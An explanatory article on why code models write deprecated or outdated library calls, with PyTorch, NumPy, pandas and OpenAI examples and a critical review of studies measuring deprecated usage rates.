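# Deprecated and outdated API usage by code models

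## Software libraries, deprecation and how code models learn

Code models are language models that write computer programs, from a single line in a programmer's editor to a whole application. They learn from large collections of existing code, most of it public and much of it years old. The software libraries this code relies on have since changed, so a model may well write a line that was normal in 2019 but uses a feature the library's maintainers now advise against or have changed or removed. Often the outdated line still works and only prints a warning, but it can also stop the program or, occasionally, produce a wrong number without warning.

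PyTorch, a popular Python library for machine learning, has twice changed which function it recommends for least-squares problems, such as fitting a straight line through scattered points. Given two matrices A and B, these functions find the matrix X that brings AX as close as possible to B. The first was `torch.gels`. In version 1.2 (August 2019), PyTorch's maintainers deprecated that name, meaning they advised against it but left it working, and recommended `torch.lstsq`. In version 1.9 (June 2021), they deprecated `torch.lstsq` and recommended `torch.linalg.lstsq`. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sequence to introduce its study of how code models handle deprecated calls.

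```python
X = torch.gels(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]    # deprecated in 1.2, removed in 1.3
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]   # new in 1.2, deprecated in 1.9, removed in 1.13
X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution        # recommended since 1.9
```

All three lines do the same job, and public repositories contain all three.

### Libraries, releases and pinned versions

A library is ready-made code that other programs can use, so a programmer who needs a least-squares solution does not have to write the algorithm. Programs use a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions, classes and parameters that its maintainers offer to outside users. For example, `torch.lstsq` is a function in PyTorch's API, and a line of code that uses it is said to call it.

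Maintainers publish a library in numbered releases. PyTorch 1.9 contained more than 3,400 commits (recorded changes to the source code) by 398 people (PyTorch, 2021). Many such changes do not affect existing programs, but some do, and the release notes list those that can break old code. For example, the notes for PyTorch 1.3.0 include a change to addition. Adding 2.5 to a tensor (PyTorch's basic array of numbers) that held the integer 1 gave 3 in version 1.2 and 3.5 from version 1.3 on.

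Whether a call is valid depends on the installed release. In *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user asked why Python could not find `lstsq` and was told to update, because the function first appeared in version 1.2.0. The same call fails in current releases because the function has since been removed, so `torch.lstsq` works only in versions 1.2 through 1.12.

Many projects avoid unexpected changes by pinning a library's version, which means fixing the release they use. A Python project usually lists its dependencies in a file, often `requirements.txt`, where the line `torch==1.12.1` makes the installer fetch exactly that release. A looser line such as `torch>=1.9` also accepts later releases, including those without `torch.lstsq`.

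Pinning keeps old calls in use, since a project that stays on PyTorch 1.12.1 can call `torch.lstsq` indefinitely. Pinning also means the newest call is not always the right one. `torch.linalg.lstsq` does not exist in version 1.7, so a project pinned to that version is correct to use `torch.lstsq`, which PyTorch later deprecated. Some programmers check the version in their code. One function that Wang and colleagues found in a public repository calls `torch.linalg.lstsq` only if PyTorch is at version 1.9 or later.

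### From warning to removal

Deprecation is meant to give users time to update their code. For example, PyTorch's *Rename gels to lstsq*, the commit behind the first of the two changes, renamed the function and updated every call to it inside PyTorch. The commit kept the old name as an alias, a second name for the same function, and added a warning to discourage people from using the old name.

At this stage the old call still gives the right answer, and the warning is easy to overlook. For example, PyTorch's *Deprecate torch.lstsq* left the function working and made it warn once when a program called it, which adds only one message to what may be a long log.

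Maintainers eventually remove deprecated functions, but the delay varies, even within one library. PyTorch removed `torch.gels` in version 1.3, announced on October 10, 2019, two months after version 1.2 deprecated it (PyTorch, 2019). It waited about 16 months to remove `torch.lstsq`, which it deleted with two other linear-algebra functions in version 1.13 in October 2022. Practice varies at least as much between libraries, from keeping deprecated calls for many years to deleting calls without any warning.

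Moving to the replacement can take more than a new name. According to PyTorch's documentation for `torch.lstsq`, the new call takes its two arguments in reverse order and returns different values. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to use this function as their example of the 1.9 change, which they describe as a simple move to another package with the same parameters and usage patterns. The old function stored the residuals, a measure of how far the solution misses, in the last rows of the solution. The new one returns them separately, so the third line of code above no longer needs the slice `[:A.size(1)]`.

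A and B have the same number of rows, so `torch.linalg.lstsq` accepts them in either order. A programmer who changes the function name without reversing the arguments gets the solution to a different problem, and PyTorch raises no error at that point.

### Why maintainers change calls and users stay behind

Wang and colleagues summarize earlier research, which found that maintainers deprecate calls to make code more readable, reduce redundancy, steer users away from bad practices and fix bugs. PyTorch seems to have removed `torch.gels` for readability. The name comes from LAPACK, an old Fortran library whose abbreviations mean little to most Python programmers. PyTorch's release notes for version 1.2 list ten other linear-algebra functions that the maintainers removed, most of them with names just as cryptic. For example, `solve` replaced `gesv`, and `cholesky` replaced `potrf`.

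The replacement for `torch.lstsq` also did more than the original. In *Torch.lstsq returns wrong results*, another forum thread, a user of the deprecated function got wrong numbers for a matrix with two identical rows, while SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, solved the same problem correctly. According to PyTorch's documentation, `torch.lstsq` was only meant for matrices of full rank, which this one was not. The advice in the thread was to switch to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which has a parameter for determining a matrix's effective rank, though PyTorch warns that one of the function's defaults may change in a future release. One of the methods that the new function can use internally is still named `gels`.

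Library users are slow to keep up with API changes. *An Empirical Study of API Stability and Adoption in the Android Ecosystem* (McDonnell, Ray and Kim, 2013) compared the history of Android's API with the histories of apps that used it. Android averaged 115 API updates a month. About 28% of the API references in the apps were outdated, with a median lag of 16 months. Developers eventually upgraded only 22% of the outdated uses. Those upgrades took about 14 months, while Android released new API versions every three months on average.

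Wang and colleagues cite the 22% figure as background to their work on Python. It describes phone apps from more than a decade ago, and "eventually" can only mean by the time the researchers looked. The figure is good evidence that programmers migrate slowly, but it is not a reliable estimate of the rate for PyTorch.

Developers are slow to replace deprecated calls because the calls still work and replacing them takes time and testing. Replacing them can also introduce mistakes. McDonnell, Ray and Kim found that code that adapted to API changes was more prone to defects than other code. A team that has pinned a library's version has no pressing reason to change its code until it needs something from a newer release. A great deal of public code is finished coursework, abandoned experiments or the software behind a published paper, which nobody will update again.

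### Learning from a mixture of versions

This is the material from which code models learn. Software first splits each file into tokens, short pieces of text such as `torch` or a single dot. For each position in the file, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimizes the loss

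L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t.

The training loss does not depend on whether the code is current. Suppose a stretch of code appears many times in the training data, and in a fraction f of those cases the programmer next used the older of two calls. If the model gives the older call probability p and the newer one 1 − p, its average loss is −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = f. The model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the proportions in its training data, regardless of which call the maintainers now recommend.

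Companies often keep their training data private, so Wang and colleagues searched public Python repositories as a stand-in. For 21 pairs of deprecated and replacement PyTorch calls, they collected 4,726 functions with the deprecated call and 6,406 with the replacement, a split of 42% to 58%. The count is rough and combines calls with very different histories, but it suggests that a model with no other clue would give the deprecated call a substantial probability. Usually the surrounding code contains clues about which call is more likely.

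A single model therefore learns `torch.gels`, `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq`, along with both orders of the arguments, with no version numbers to distinguish them. The dependency file that would show which version the code uses is separate from the code that makes the call, and many repositories have no such file. Wang and colleagues add that developers of code models generally do not filter deprecated calls out of the training data.

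Most models then go through further training on sample answers to instructions and on programming tasks with automatic tests. This training changes which learned patterns a model tends to produce. But the tests run on a particular release of each library, and a deprecated call can pass them.

A model's training data also ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a cutoff of January 2021 could not have learned that PyTorch would deprecate `torch.lstsq` that June, and would need that information in its prompt, the text it receives as input. With a cutoff of January 2024, the training data could include the deprecation notice, the removal and plenty of code that uses the replacement, along with all the older code still online. A cutoff can therefore explain why a model never produces a recent call, but not why it keeps producing an old one years after the replacement arrived.

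The cutoff is also a blurry boundary. If programmers take a year or more to adopt a new call, as the Android developers did, a release from the last few months before the cutoff will barely appear in the training data.

### Completing a line, following an instruction, working as an agent

Researchers have tested code models in three quite different situations, and a result from one may not hold in another.

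Line completion is the task closest to a model's original training. The model receives the beginning of a file or function and continues it, as autocomplete does in an editor. To test models this way, Wang and colleagues took real functions from public repositories, cut each one off just before the line with the deprecated or replacement call, and had models write what came next, taking the most probable token at each step. The existing code matters a great deal in this setting, because the model is continuing code that someone else wrote and that may be years old.

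An instruction is a request in ordinary language, such as "write a function that fits a line to these points with PyTorch." There may be no earlier code to continue and no hint of a version unless the user supplies one, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Completion and instruction overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to instruct GPT-3.5, a general-purpose chat model from OpenAI, to write the next line of a function.

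A coding agent repeatedly reads files, runs commands and revises its code based on the results. It can find the pinned version of a library in `requirements.txt` or look up the documentation for that release. Running the code also reveals some errors without a lookup. If an agent writes `torch.lstsq` in a project with PyTorch 1.13, the program fails at that line, which gives the agent a reason to look for the replacement. With PyTorch 1.12, the same call returns an answer and a single warning. The tests pass, and the agent may well finish with the deprecated call still in place.

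## What counts as outdated code

Code that programmers call outdated may print a warning, stop the program, return a different number than it used to, or still work correctly and only look dated. Studies of code models usually count only one or two of these cases, so a reported rate of outdated code is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the study counted.

### Four kinds

A deprecated call still works, but the library's maintainers advise against using it. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers, has two functions that round toward zero, `np.fix` and `np.trunc`. Its maintainers deprecated `np.fix` in version 2.5.0 and recommended `np.trunc`, which does the same thing faster.

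```python
np.fix(x)      # NumPy 2.5: right answer, plus a deprecation warning
np.trunc(x)    # replacement
```

A removed call no longer exists in the installed version, so a program stops when it reaches the call. OpenAI removed calls in version 1.0 of its Python client, the library programs use to send requests to its models. Microsoft's *Migrating to the OpenAI Python API library 1.x* uses the new form, in which a program creates a client object and then makes calls through it.

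```python
openai.ChatCompletion.create(model=m, messages=msgs)      # removed in 1.0
client.chat.completions.create(model=m, messages=msgs)    # replacement
```

A changed call keeps its name but has different parameters or defaults. Some changed calls fail at once. For example, NumPy's maintainers removed the `interpolation` parameter of `np.percentile` in version 2.4, so code that still uses it stops with an error. Other changed calls keep running with a new default. In pandas, a popular library for tables of data, text replacement no longer treats the search text as a pattern by default, according to the release notes, *What’s new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023).

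```python
np.percentile(x, 50, interpolation="nearest")   # fails from NumPy 2.4; now method="nearest"
s.str.replace(r"\d+", "")                       # pandas 1 deletes digits, pandas 2 does not
```

pandas 1 treated `\d+` as a pattern meaning "one or more digits", so it turned "Room 12" into "Room ". From version 2.0, pandas searches for the literal text `\d+`, doesn't find it, and returns "Room 12" unchanged.

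Changed calls may well be the largest group. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 updates from the release notes of popular Python libraries. Of these, 128 modified an existing call, 97 added a new one, and 45 deprecated or removed one. Their "modified" group is somewhat broader than the definition here because it includes renamed functions, and they count deprecated and removed calls together.

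A superseded idiom still works and is not deprecated, but current practice has replaced it. The replacement in the OpenAI example is now superseded itself, since OpenAI calls its newer Responses interface the primary one and describes Chat Completions as "the previous standard (supported indefinitely)".

```python
client.chat.completions.create(model=m, messages=msgs)    # works, with indefinite support
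client.responses.create(model=m, input=question)          # OpenAI's primary interface
```

The line between a superseded idiom and a deprecated call is not sharp. In NumPy 2.4, `np.fix` was "pending deprecation". The maintainers already recommended `np.trunc`, and type checkers, which examine code without running it, might report `np.fix`, but the function was not deprecated until the next release. OpenAI's *Deprecations* has a similar status, "legacy", for models and services that no longer receive updates and that the company expects to deprecate at some point. Under the definitions here, such calls are superseded until they are formally deprecated.

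### Outdated for which version?

Which of these labels fits a call depends on the installed release, as with `torch.lstsq`. For example, NumPy 2.0 deprecated `np.trapz`, which estimates the area under a curve using trapezoids, in favor of `np.trapezoid`, a new name for the same calculation. NumPy 2.4 removed `np.trapz`.

| Installed version | `np.trapz(y, x)` | `np.trapezoid(y, x)` |
|---|---|---|
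| 1.26 | works | fails, does not exist yet |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | works, with a warning | works |
| 2.4 and later | fails | works |

In a project pinned to NumPy 1.26, only the old call runs, so replacing it with the new one breaks the program. Projects also can't always rely on warnings to learn of a change in advance, because NumPy's maintainers cautioned that some API changes in 2.0 may not have produced warnings in 1.26.

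When a call does not match the installed library version, changing either one fixes the problem. In *How to migrate openai*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user ran old code with a new client and got an error message that listed both fixes. The user could run `openai migrate` to rewrite the code for version 1.0, or install the old release with `pip install openai==0.28`, which would make the old code correct again. The user tried `openai migrate`, but it failed because it did not yet support Windows.

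Old versions are common in public code. For *LibEvoBench*, a benchmark of how well models know the different releases of a library, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 70,000 `requirements.txt` files from GitHub, skipping duplicates and repositories with fewer than ten stars. They placed every exact version pin on a scale from 0, the oldest release of that library that anyone had pinned, to 1, the latest. The pins spread over the whole scale, with a large share well below the midpoint.

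The pattern also held for PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy individually, where many projects used versions several years old. Cipollone and colleagues wanted to test models on the ten most used versions of each library, but had to leave out SciPy 1.5, released in 2020, because it was too old for their analysis software. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the public calls they tracked were added, removed or given different parameters within the versions covered.

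The survey probably overstates how outdated actively developed projects are. A `requirements.txt` file records the version someone chose when they last edited it, and a repository can keep its stars for years after its owner stops maintaining it. The survey also left out looser requirements, which are less likely to fall behind than exact pins. Still, a model working on existing repositories will often encounter old versions, so always writing the newest call will sometimes be wrong.

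Pinning a library version does not keep a hosted service available, because the service runs on the provider's computers. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would shut down its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, on August 26, 2026. An old client library would still contain the functions for calling the API, but those calls would fail after the shutdown. Whether such a call is outdated therefore depends on the date, regardless of which library version the project has installed.

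### Calls with no replacement

A deprecated call need not have a replacement. NumPy 2.0 removed `np.issctype` and several related functions from its main namespace "without replacement" because few people used them. It also removed `numpy.who`, which listed the arrays in memory; the suggested alternative was the variable explorer in an editor such as Spyder. NumPy deprecated `disp`, which displayed a message, in 2.0 and removed it in 2.4. The advice was to write one's own printing function.

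These calls are outdated by any reasonable standard. To fix one, a model has to work out what the line was for and then rewrite or delete it, because swapping one name for another is not enough.

Deprecated calls without a replacement also tend to drop out of the statistics. The usual measure, the deprecated usage rate, is the percentage of completions that use the deprecated call among those that use either it or its replacement. If there is no replacement, every completion counted uses the deprecated call, so the rate is always 100%. Ashik and colleagues excluded deprecated calls for which the maintainers suggested no alternative, because their test asked models to adopt the alternative. This made sense for their test, but it means the results describe the easier cases.

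### Changes that no error reveals

A change of default is harder to spot because the code looks the same before and after. For example, programs often convert pandas dates to whole numbers and divide by a billion to get the number of seconds since the start of 1970. This worked because pandas stored dates in nanoseconds. According to pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026), dates it reads from text are now in microseconds by default, so the whole numbers are 1,000 times smaller.

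```python
t = pd.to_datetime(["2024-03-22 11:36"])
t.astype("int64") // 10**9    # pandas 2: 1711107360    pandas 3: 1711107
```

The first number represents March 22, 2024 when read as seconds, and the second represents January 20, 1970. Both versions run without an error. The maintainers advise setting the unit explicitly with `as_unit()` before the conversion.

NumPy's own least-squares function, `np.linalg.lstsq`, changed in a less visible way. It treats a matrix's singular values, which show how close the columns are to duplicating each other, as zero if they fall below a cutoff. The cutoff is `rcond` times the largest singular value. In version 2.0 the default for `rcond` went from

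ε to ε · max(M, N),

where ε is the machine precision (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ordinary decimal numbers) and M and N are the numbers of rows and columns. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 50 columns, the cutoff became 10,000 times larger. Most problems have no singular values between the two cutoffs and give the same answer as before. If two columns are almost identical, however, the old default may treat them as separate and the new one as duplicates, with very different coefficients. Earlier releases printed a warning that the default would change; once it had, a program that wanted the old behavior needed `rcond=-1`.

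A search for deprecated names finds neither of these problems, and a test finds them only if it checks the actual number. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), a study of how 11 models update code from Python 2 to Python 3, separates such problems from easily spotted ones in its 60 test snippets. Twenty snippets use features with an obvious modern equivalent, such as `has_key`, which checks whether a dictionary contains a key. Another 20 can give different results in Python 3 without raising an error. For instance, `5/2` is 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. The last 20 need no change and test whether a model damages working code.

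A call whose behavior has changed is outdated only if the code relies on the old behavior. For example, older versions of pandas guessed the format of each date separately, so they read 13-01-2000 and 12-01-2000 as January 13 and December 1. Version 2.0 takes the format from the first date and reads the second as January 12, which is almost certainly what the user meant. The change made old code that parses these dates more correct, so that code is not outdated.

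### Invented calls and old packages

Models also write calls that have never existed. `np.trapezium` would be a reasonable name for NumPy's trapezoid function, but no release has used it. On NumPy 2.4, `np.trapezium` and the removed function `np.trapz` both raise an `AttributeError`, so telling the invented call from the removed one requires the library's history. `np.trapezoid` also raises an `AttributeError` on NumPy 1.26, because it was added in a later release. A call is anachronistic if it exists in some version of the library but not in the one requested.

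Whether a call was removed or invented matters for repair. A removed call was once correct, so there is usually a release note that names its replacement and an old version in which it still runs, whereas an invented call has neither.

Cipollone and colleagues separate outdated calls from invented ones automatically, by looking up each call in a record of what every release contained. Because documentation can omit valid names, they also installed each version and inspected its contents. `torch.Size`, for example, was part of PyTorch from its earliest releases but did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024, so a check based on documentation alone would have classed it as invented. A call that was removed before the oldest release in their record would still be classed as invented.

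Choosing an outdated package version is a separate problem from writing an outdated call. If a model writes `openai==0.28` in the dependency file and `openai.ChatCompletion.create` in the program, the call is valid for that release. The release may still be a poor choice for a new project, because it is years old and may lack security fixes. A model can also request the latest release and then write calls that the release no longer contains. A scanner for vulnerable packages can catch the first problem but not the second. Fixing the first can also cause the second, since a safe release may lack calls that the program depends on.

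### Superseded idioms in model output

Superseded idioms are the hardest kind to count because they raise no errors and someone has to decide which form is current. Pudari and Ernst (2023), in *From Copilot to Pilot*, made an early attempt with GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool introduced in June 2021. They chose 25 idioms that are popular in open-source Python and gave Copilot a comment naming each task, with as little code as possible so that the prompt would not force a particular style. Copilot's first suggestion was the idiomatic form in 2 of the 25 cases. The idiomatic form appeared lower in its top ten suggestions in another 8 cases and was missing from the top ten in the other 15.

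The results for JavaScript were similar. Of 25 practices from Airbnb's style guide, Copilot used 3 in its first suggestion and another 5 lower in its top ten. When asked to copy an array, it created an empty array of the same length and filled it one element at a time in a loop. The style guide recommends `[...items]`, a syntax added to JavaScript in 2015, so the loop is an older way of copying. Many of the other cases don't involve an older method. Python has had list comprehensions, a compact way to build one list from another, since 2000, so using a loop instead is wordy rather than outdated. The study therefore shows that Copilot often missed the preferred style, but not how often it chose a superseded one. It also covered just 50 small tasks, and Copilot's original model was replaced long ago.

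The tendency persisted in later models. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that language models tend to default to the older syntax of Python's `typing` module, which programmers use to label the kind of value a function expects. The older syntax for a value that may be an integer or missing is `Optional[int]`. Since Python 3.10, programmers can write `int | None` instead, which needs no import. The paper makes this remark as part of a broad review and does not give a measured rate.

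Whether an old idiom is a fault also depends on what the developer wants. If every function in a file uses `Optional[int]` and the developer asks for one more, writing it in the same style keeps the file consistent, and it will work in any version of Python 3 that the project is likely to use. Pudari and Ernst, who scored Copilot against general style rules, argue that such a tool should ideally detect a project's own style and follow it. A removed call is a fault whatever style the developer prefers, because it won't run. A deprecated call is harmless in a project that stays on its pinned version, but will need repair in one that plans to upgrade.

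Models can also break working code by updating old idioms without being asked. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) examined 100 old files in PHP, a language behind many websites, and separated the changes that a newer PHP version required from those that were optional. It compared the models' rewrites with the untouched files. In one file, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, added type declarations and modern text functions, and the result failed one of four hidden checks of the file's behavior. Of the untouched files, 83 were compatible with the newer version. No model's rewrites left more than 59 compatible, and most of the files that lost compatibility had not required any changes.

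## How often code models choose the deprecated call

In the best-known measurement, code models used the deprecated call in 25% to 38% of the completions that contained either that call or its replacement. The figure comes from the study of PyTorch and seven other Python libraries discussed above, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first released as *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?* and revised in 2025. Its models date from 2022 to 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current tools. They still matter because later papers keep quoting them, often wrongly, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on current models.

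### 145 pairs and 28,125 prompts

Wang and colleagues read the documentation and change logs of NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers, a library for running language models. They collected 145 pairs, each matching a deprecated call with a replacement named in a notice. When a call had several replacements, they made a separate pair for each.

Some of the calls on their list no longer exist. For example, `torch.lstsq` was removed before PyTorch 2.3.0, the release they worked from. Their "deprecated" calls therefore include both calls that print a warning and calls that stop the program.

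The researchers then searched Sourcegraph, a code search service, for public Python files containing either call in a pair. Python programmers often import a library under a short name, such as `pd` for pandas, so the researchers traced these back to the full names. From 113,660 files, they extracted 9,022 "outdated" functions, which contain a deprecated call, and 19,103 "up-to-date" functions, which contain a replacement.

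Seven models then completed the functions, starting just before the line with the call. Three were versions of Salesforce's CodeGen with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion weights. The others were DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion), CodeLlama (7 billion) and GPT-3.5.

### From completions to rates

A script compared the call in each completion with the pair from the original function. Suppose the missing line was `X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`. The labels would then be:

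| Line the model writes | Label |
|---|---|
| `X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution` | replacement |
| `X = torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).solution` | replacement |
| `X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution` | deprecated |
| `X = torch.linalg.pinv(A) @ B` | irrelevant |

The label depends only on which function the model calls, so `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` counts as a success even though its arguments are in the wrong order. The line with `pinv` solves the same least-squares problem by another method, but it counts as irrelevant because it calls neither function in the pair.

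Wang and colleagues call a completion plausible if it contains either call in the pair. If a model writes N completions, of which D use the deprecated call and R use the replacement, the two measures are

API usage plausibility = (D + R) / N

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R).

Irrelevant completions lower the plausibility and have no effect on the deprecated usage rate.

The seven models had deprecated usage rates of 25% to 38% over all prompts. The rates were 70% to 90% in outdated functions and 9% to 18% in up-to-date ones. The same model could therefore tend to use the old call in one file and the new one in another, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clues in the surrounding code.

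Wang and colleagues judged every function by library releases from around spring 2024, whatever version its author had installed. The deprecated usage rate for outdated functions therefore includes some correct calls and is not an error rate. For example, a model that wrote `torch.lstsq` for a project on PyTorch 1.7 raised the rate, even though the call was right for that version.

The rate for up-to-date functions is closer to an error rate. These functions already used the replacement, so the installed version presumably included it, and there was less justification for the deprecated call. But both calls often work for a few releases, so only some of these completions would have failed.

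### Why the headline depends on the mix

CodeLlama's plausibility was 21.6% in outdated functions and 24.3% in up-to-date ones, and its deprecated usage rates were 86.9% and 12.1%, respectively. The counts below follow from these percentages and show how the results for the two kinds of function combine.

| CodeLlama, 7 billion weights | Outdated functions | Up-to-date functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
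| Prompts | 9,022 | 19,103 | 28,125 |
| Completions with either call | 1,949 | 4,642 | 6,591 |
| Completions with the deprecated call | 1,693 | 562 | 2,255 |
| Deprecated usage rate | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |

The overall rate of 34.2% averages two very different rates, and it is closer to the lower one because there were about twice as many up-to-date functions as outdated ones. That ratio reflects what a code search returned for 145 pairs, so it doesn't measure how often programmers work on old code.

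Let w be the share of prompts that come from outdated functions. If CodeLlama behaves the same way within each kind of function, its overall rate is

(0.216 × 0.869 × w + 0.243 × 0.121 × (1 − w)) / (0.216 × w + 0.243 × (1 − w)).

The same model's rate of deprecated calls varies with w, the share of outdated functions. In the study, w is 0.32 and the rate is 34%. With equal numbers of outdated and up-to-date functions, the rate is about 47%. It would be 19% for a programmer who meets outdated code one time in ten, and 70% for someone who maintains mostly old projects, with w at 0.8.

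Comparing libraries by their overall rates has the same problem. Only 16% of the NumPy functions were outdated, compared with 61% of the Transformers functions, so a model with CodeLlama's average behavior would score 23% on NumPy and 56% on Transformers even if it knew both libraries equally well. Wang and colleagues found large differences between libraries and attributed them to how each library deprecates its calls, but a fair comparison has to separate outdated functions from up-to-date ones.

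The separate rates also give some libraries far more weight than others. PyTorch supplied more than half of the outdated functions. The Transformers library supplied 29 of the 145 pairs but only 163 prompts, and pandas supplied 138 prompts. The results cover eight libraries but mostly reflect PyTorch and, to a lesser extent, TensorFlow.

The study's printed totals of 9,022 outdated and 19,103 up-to-date functions do not match its figures for the eight libraries, which add up to 9,087 and 18,340. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reused the data and gives the latter counts. With these, CodeLlama's overall rate becomes 35.0%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

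### What the rate leaves out

A bigger weakness is that the deprecated usage rate describes only a small part of what the models wrote. Depending on the model, just 9% to 23% of completions were plausible, meaning that they contained either the deprecated call or its replacement. CodeLlama wrote the deprecated call in 2,255 of 28,125 completions, or 8%. GPT-3.5 had a deprecated usage rate of 37.4%, but only 13.2% of its completions were plausible, so the deprecated call appeared in about 5% of all its completions.

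The 37.4% figure for GPT-3.5 is the deprecated share of its plausible completions, but three later papers report it as a share of all the API calls the model wrote. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's API predictions are deprecated. Tran and colleagues repeat the claim, as do Liu, He and colleagues (2026) in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. This error makes deprecated calls look more than seven times as common as they were on the prompts tested.

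Wang and colleagues chose only prompts where the next line of the original function used one of the 145 pairs. Most lines of a program use none of them, so in everyday work a GPT-3.5 user would have seen these deprecated calls in well under 5% of lines. But a completion labeled irrelevant could contain some other deprecated call that the label did not record, so the study cannot show how often a programmer would have encountered a deprecated call of any kind.

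Irrelevant completions need not be mistakes either. Liu and colleagues had a model complete a function that checks whether an object is close enough to its target position. Of five completions, one used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`. These measure closeness in somewhat different ways, and any of them might suit the program. Low plausibility therefore shows that there were many ways to continue the code, and is weak evidence that a model is bad at choosing calls.

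The labels don't account for parameters, so the study also misses calls that kept their names but changed in other ways, such as `np.percentile`. These calls may well be the largest group of outdated code.

All the data is from Python, so results may differ for languages whose compilers check each call before the program runs. All the models except GPT-3.5 are small by today's standards. Some models' training data could not have included every replacement. DeepSeek-Coder's ended in February 2023, more than a year before PyTorch 2.3.0 came out.

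### Later studies of the same 145 pairs

Three later groups reused the 145 pairs to test ways of changing a model's weights. Each group first identified when the unchanged models wrote deprecated calls, so their papers contain new measurements. None of the groups reported the deprecated usage rate as Wang and colleagues defined it.

Tran and colleagues retested DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2, CodeLlama and the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model. They also report a "deprecated API usage rate", but theirs is a share of all outputs, including those with neither the deprecated call nor its replacement. The rate ranged from 22.7% to 63.0% on a set made up mostly of outdated functions and from 4.9% to 10.8% on up-to-date ones. They moved some up-to-date functions into the first set because the model had written the deprecated call there, which somewhat exaggerates the gap.

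In their results for the mostly outdated set, 57.4% of StarCoder2's outputs contained the deprecated call, 7.2% the replacement and 35.4% neither. Its deprecated usage rate as originally defined, which excludes outputs with neither call, was therefore 57.4 / (57.4 + 7.2), or 89%. This is within the range that Wang and colleagues found for outdated functions.

Nearly 65% of StarCoder2's outputs, however, were plausible, meaning they contained one of the two calls, while none of the original seven models got above about 23% overall. Tran and colleagues let the models write up to 128 tokens and searched the whole output for the names, which gives a call more chances to appear than a single line does. Their choice of prompts would also raise the figure. Any rate calculated over all outputs depends heavily on such details, which is a good reason to divide by the number of plausible outputs instead.

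Lin et al. and Liu et al. both started from a larger collection of 65,596 functions that used a replacement call. Lin et al. had each of three small models complete every function three times, always taking the most probable token, and kept the cases where all three completions used the deprecated call. This left a little over 900 cases per model, or about 1.4% of the collection. That is roughly in line with the original study, where CodeLlama's result works out to 2.9% of completions in up-to-date functions.

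Liu and colleagues instead let the models vary their answers. They drew five completions for each function and kept the function if at least one completion contained the deprecated call. Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model with 3 billion weights, produced 6,055 such cases. Between 1.8% and 9.2% of its individual completions therefore contained a deprecated call, where the lower figure assumes one such completion per case and the upper figure assumes all five.

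| Study | What the percentage counts | Up-to-date functions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | deprecated calls among completions with either call | 9% to 18% |
| Tran and colleagues | outputs with the deprecated call among all outputs | 4.9% to 10.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | functions where all three completions used the deprecated call | about 1.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | functions where at least one of five completions used it | 6.4% to 9.2% |

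All four studies suggest that small models still wrote the deprecated call in rare cases when the surrounding code was up to date. Repeated sampling makes these cases easier to detect. A model that never writes the old call when it always takes the most probable token may still suggest it to one user in a hundred when its output is sampled.

Qwen2.5-Coder, released in September 2024, is the newest model in any of these studies, so the papers from 2025 and 2026 add evidence about more functions but little about newer models.

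### Measurements of newer models

The closest recent measurement is a Google test with 117 requests for Python or TypeScript code that uses its Gemini models, described in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026). Google has replaced its earlier software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries for writing such code. An answer failed if it used an old SDK.

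Without any help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash each passed 6.8% of the tests (8 of 117), and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. In the remaining cases, 93% for each 3.0 model and 72% for 3.1 Pro, the models used an old SDK, so models from 2026 could still choose outdated code most of the time. The instructions came with no old file to imitate, so surrounding code cannot explain the result.

The test is like measuring the deprecated usage rate for a single pair, but with whole libraries instead of calls. Its result can't be treated as an average over many pairs, because Google's developers chose a library that they had already seen models struggle with. The 93% shows how high the rate can be when the replacement is recent, and the rate for a long-established replacement might well be near zero. Google also warns in its documentation that coding agents often suggest older SDKs, but it gives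 no rate.

Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a similar case but doesn't report how often it happens. Microsoft asked an agent to set up a project for SharePoint, its document-sharing service. The agent used the old command-line tool, even when told to use the new one. But Microsoft ran the test before it had widely released the new tool. The old tool was still the standard choice, so only the run with the explicit instruction was clearly a failure.

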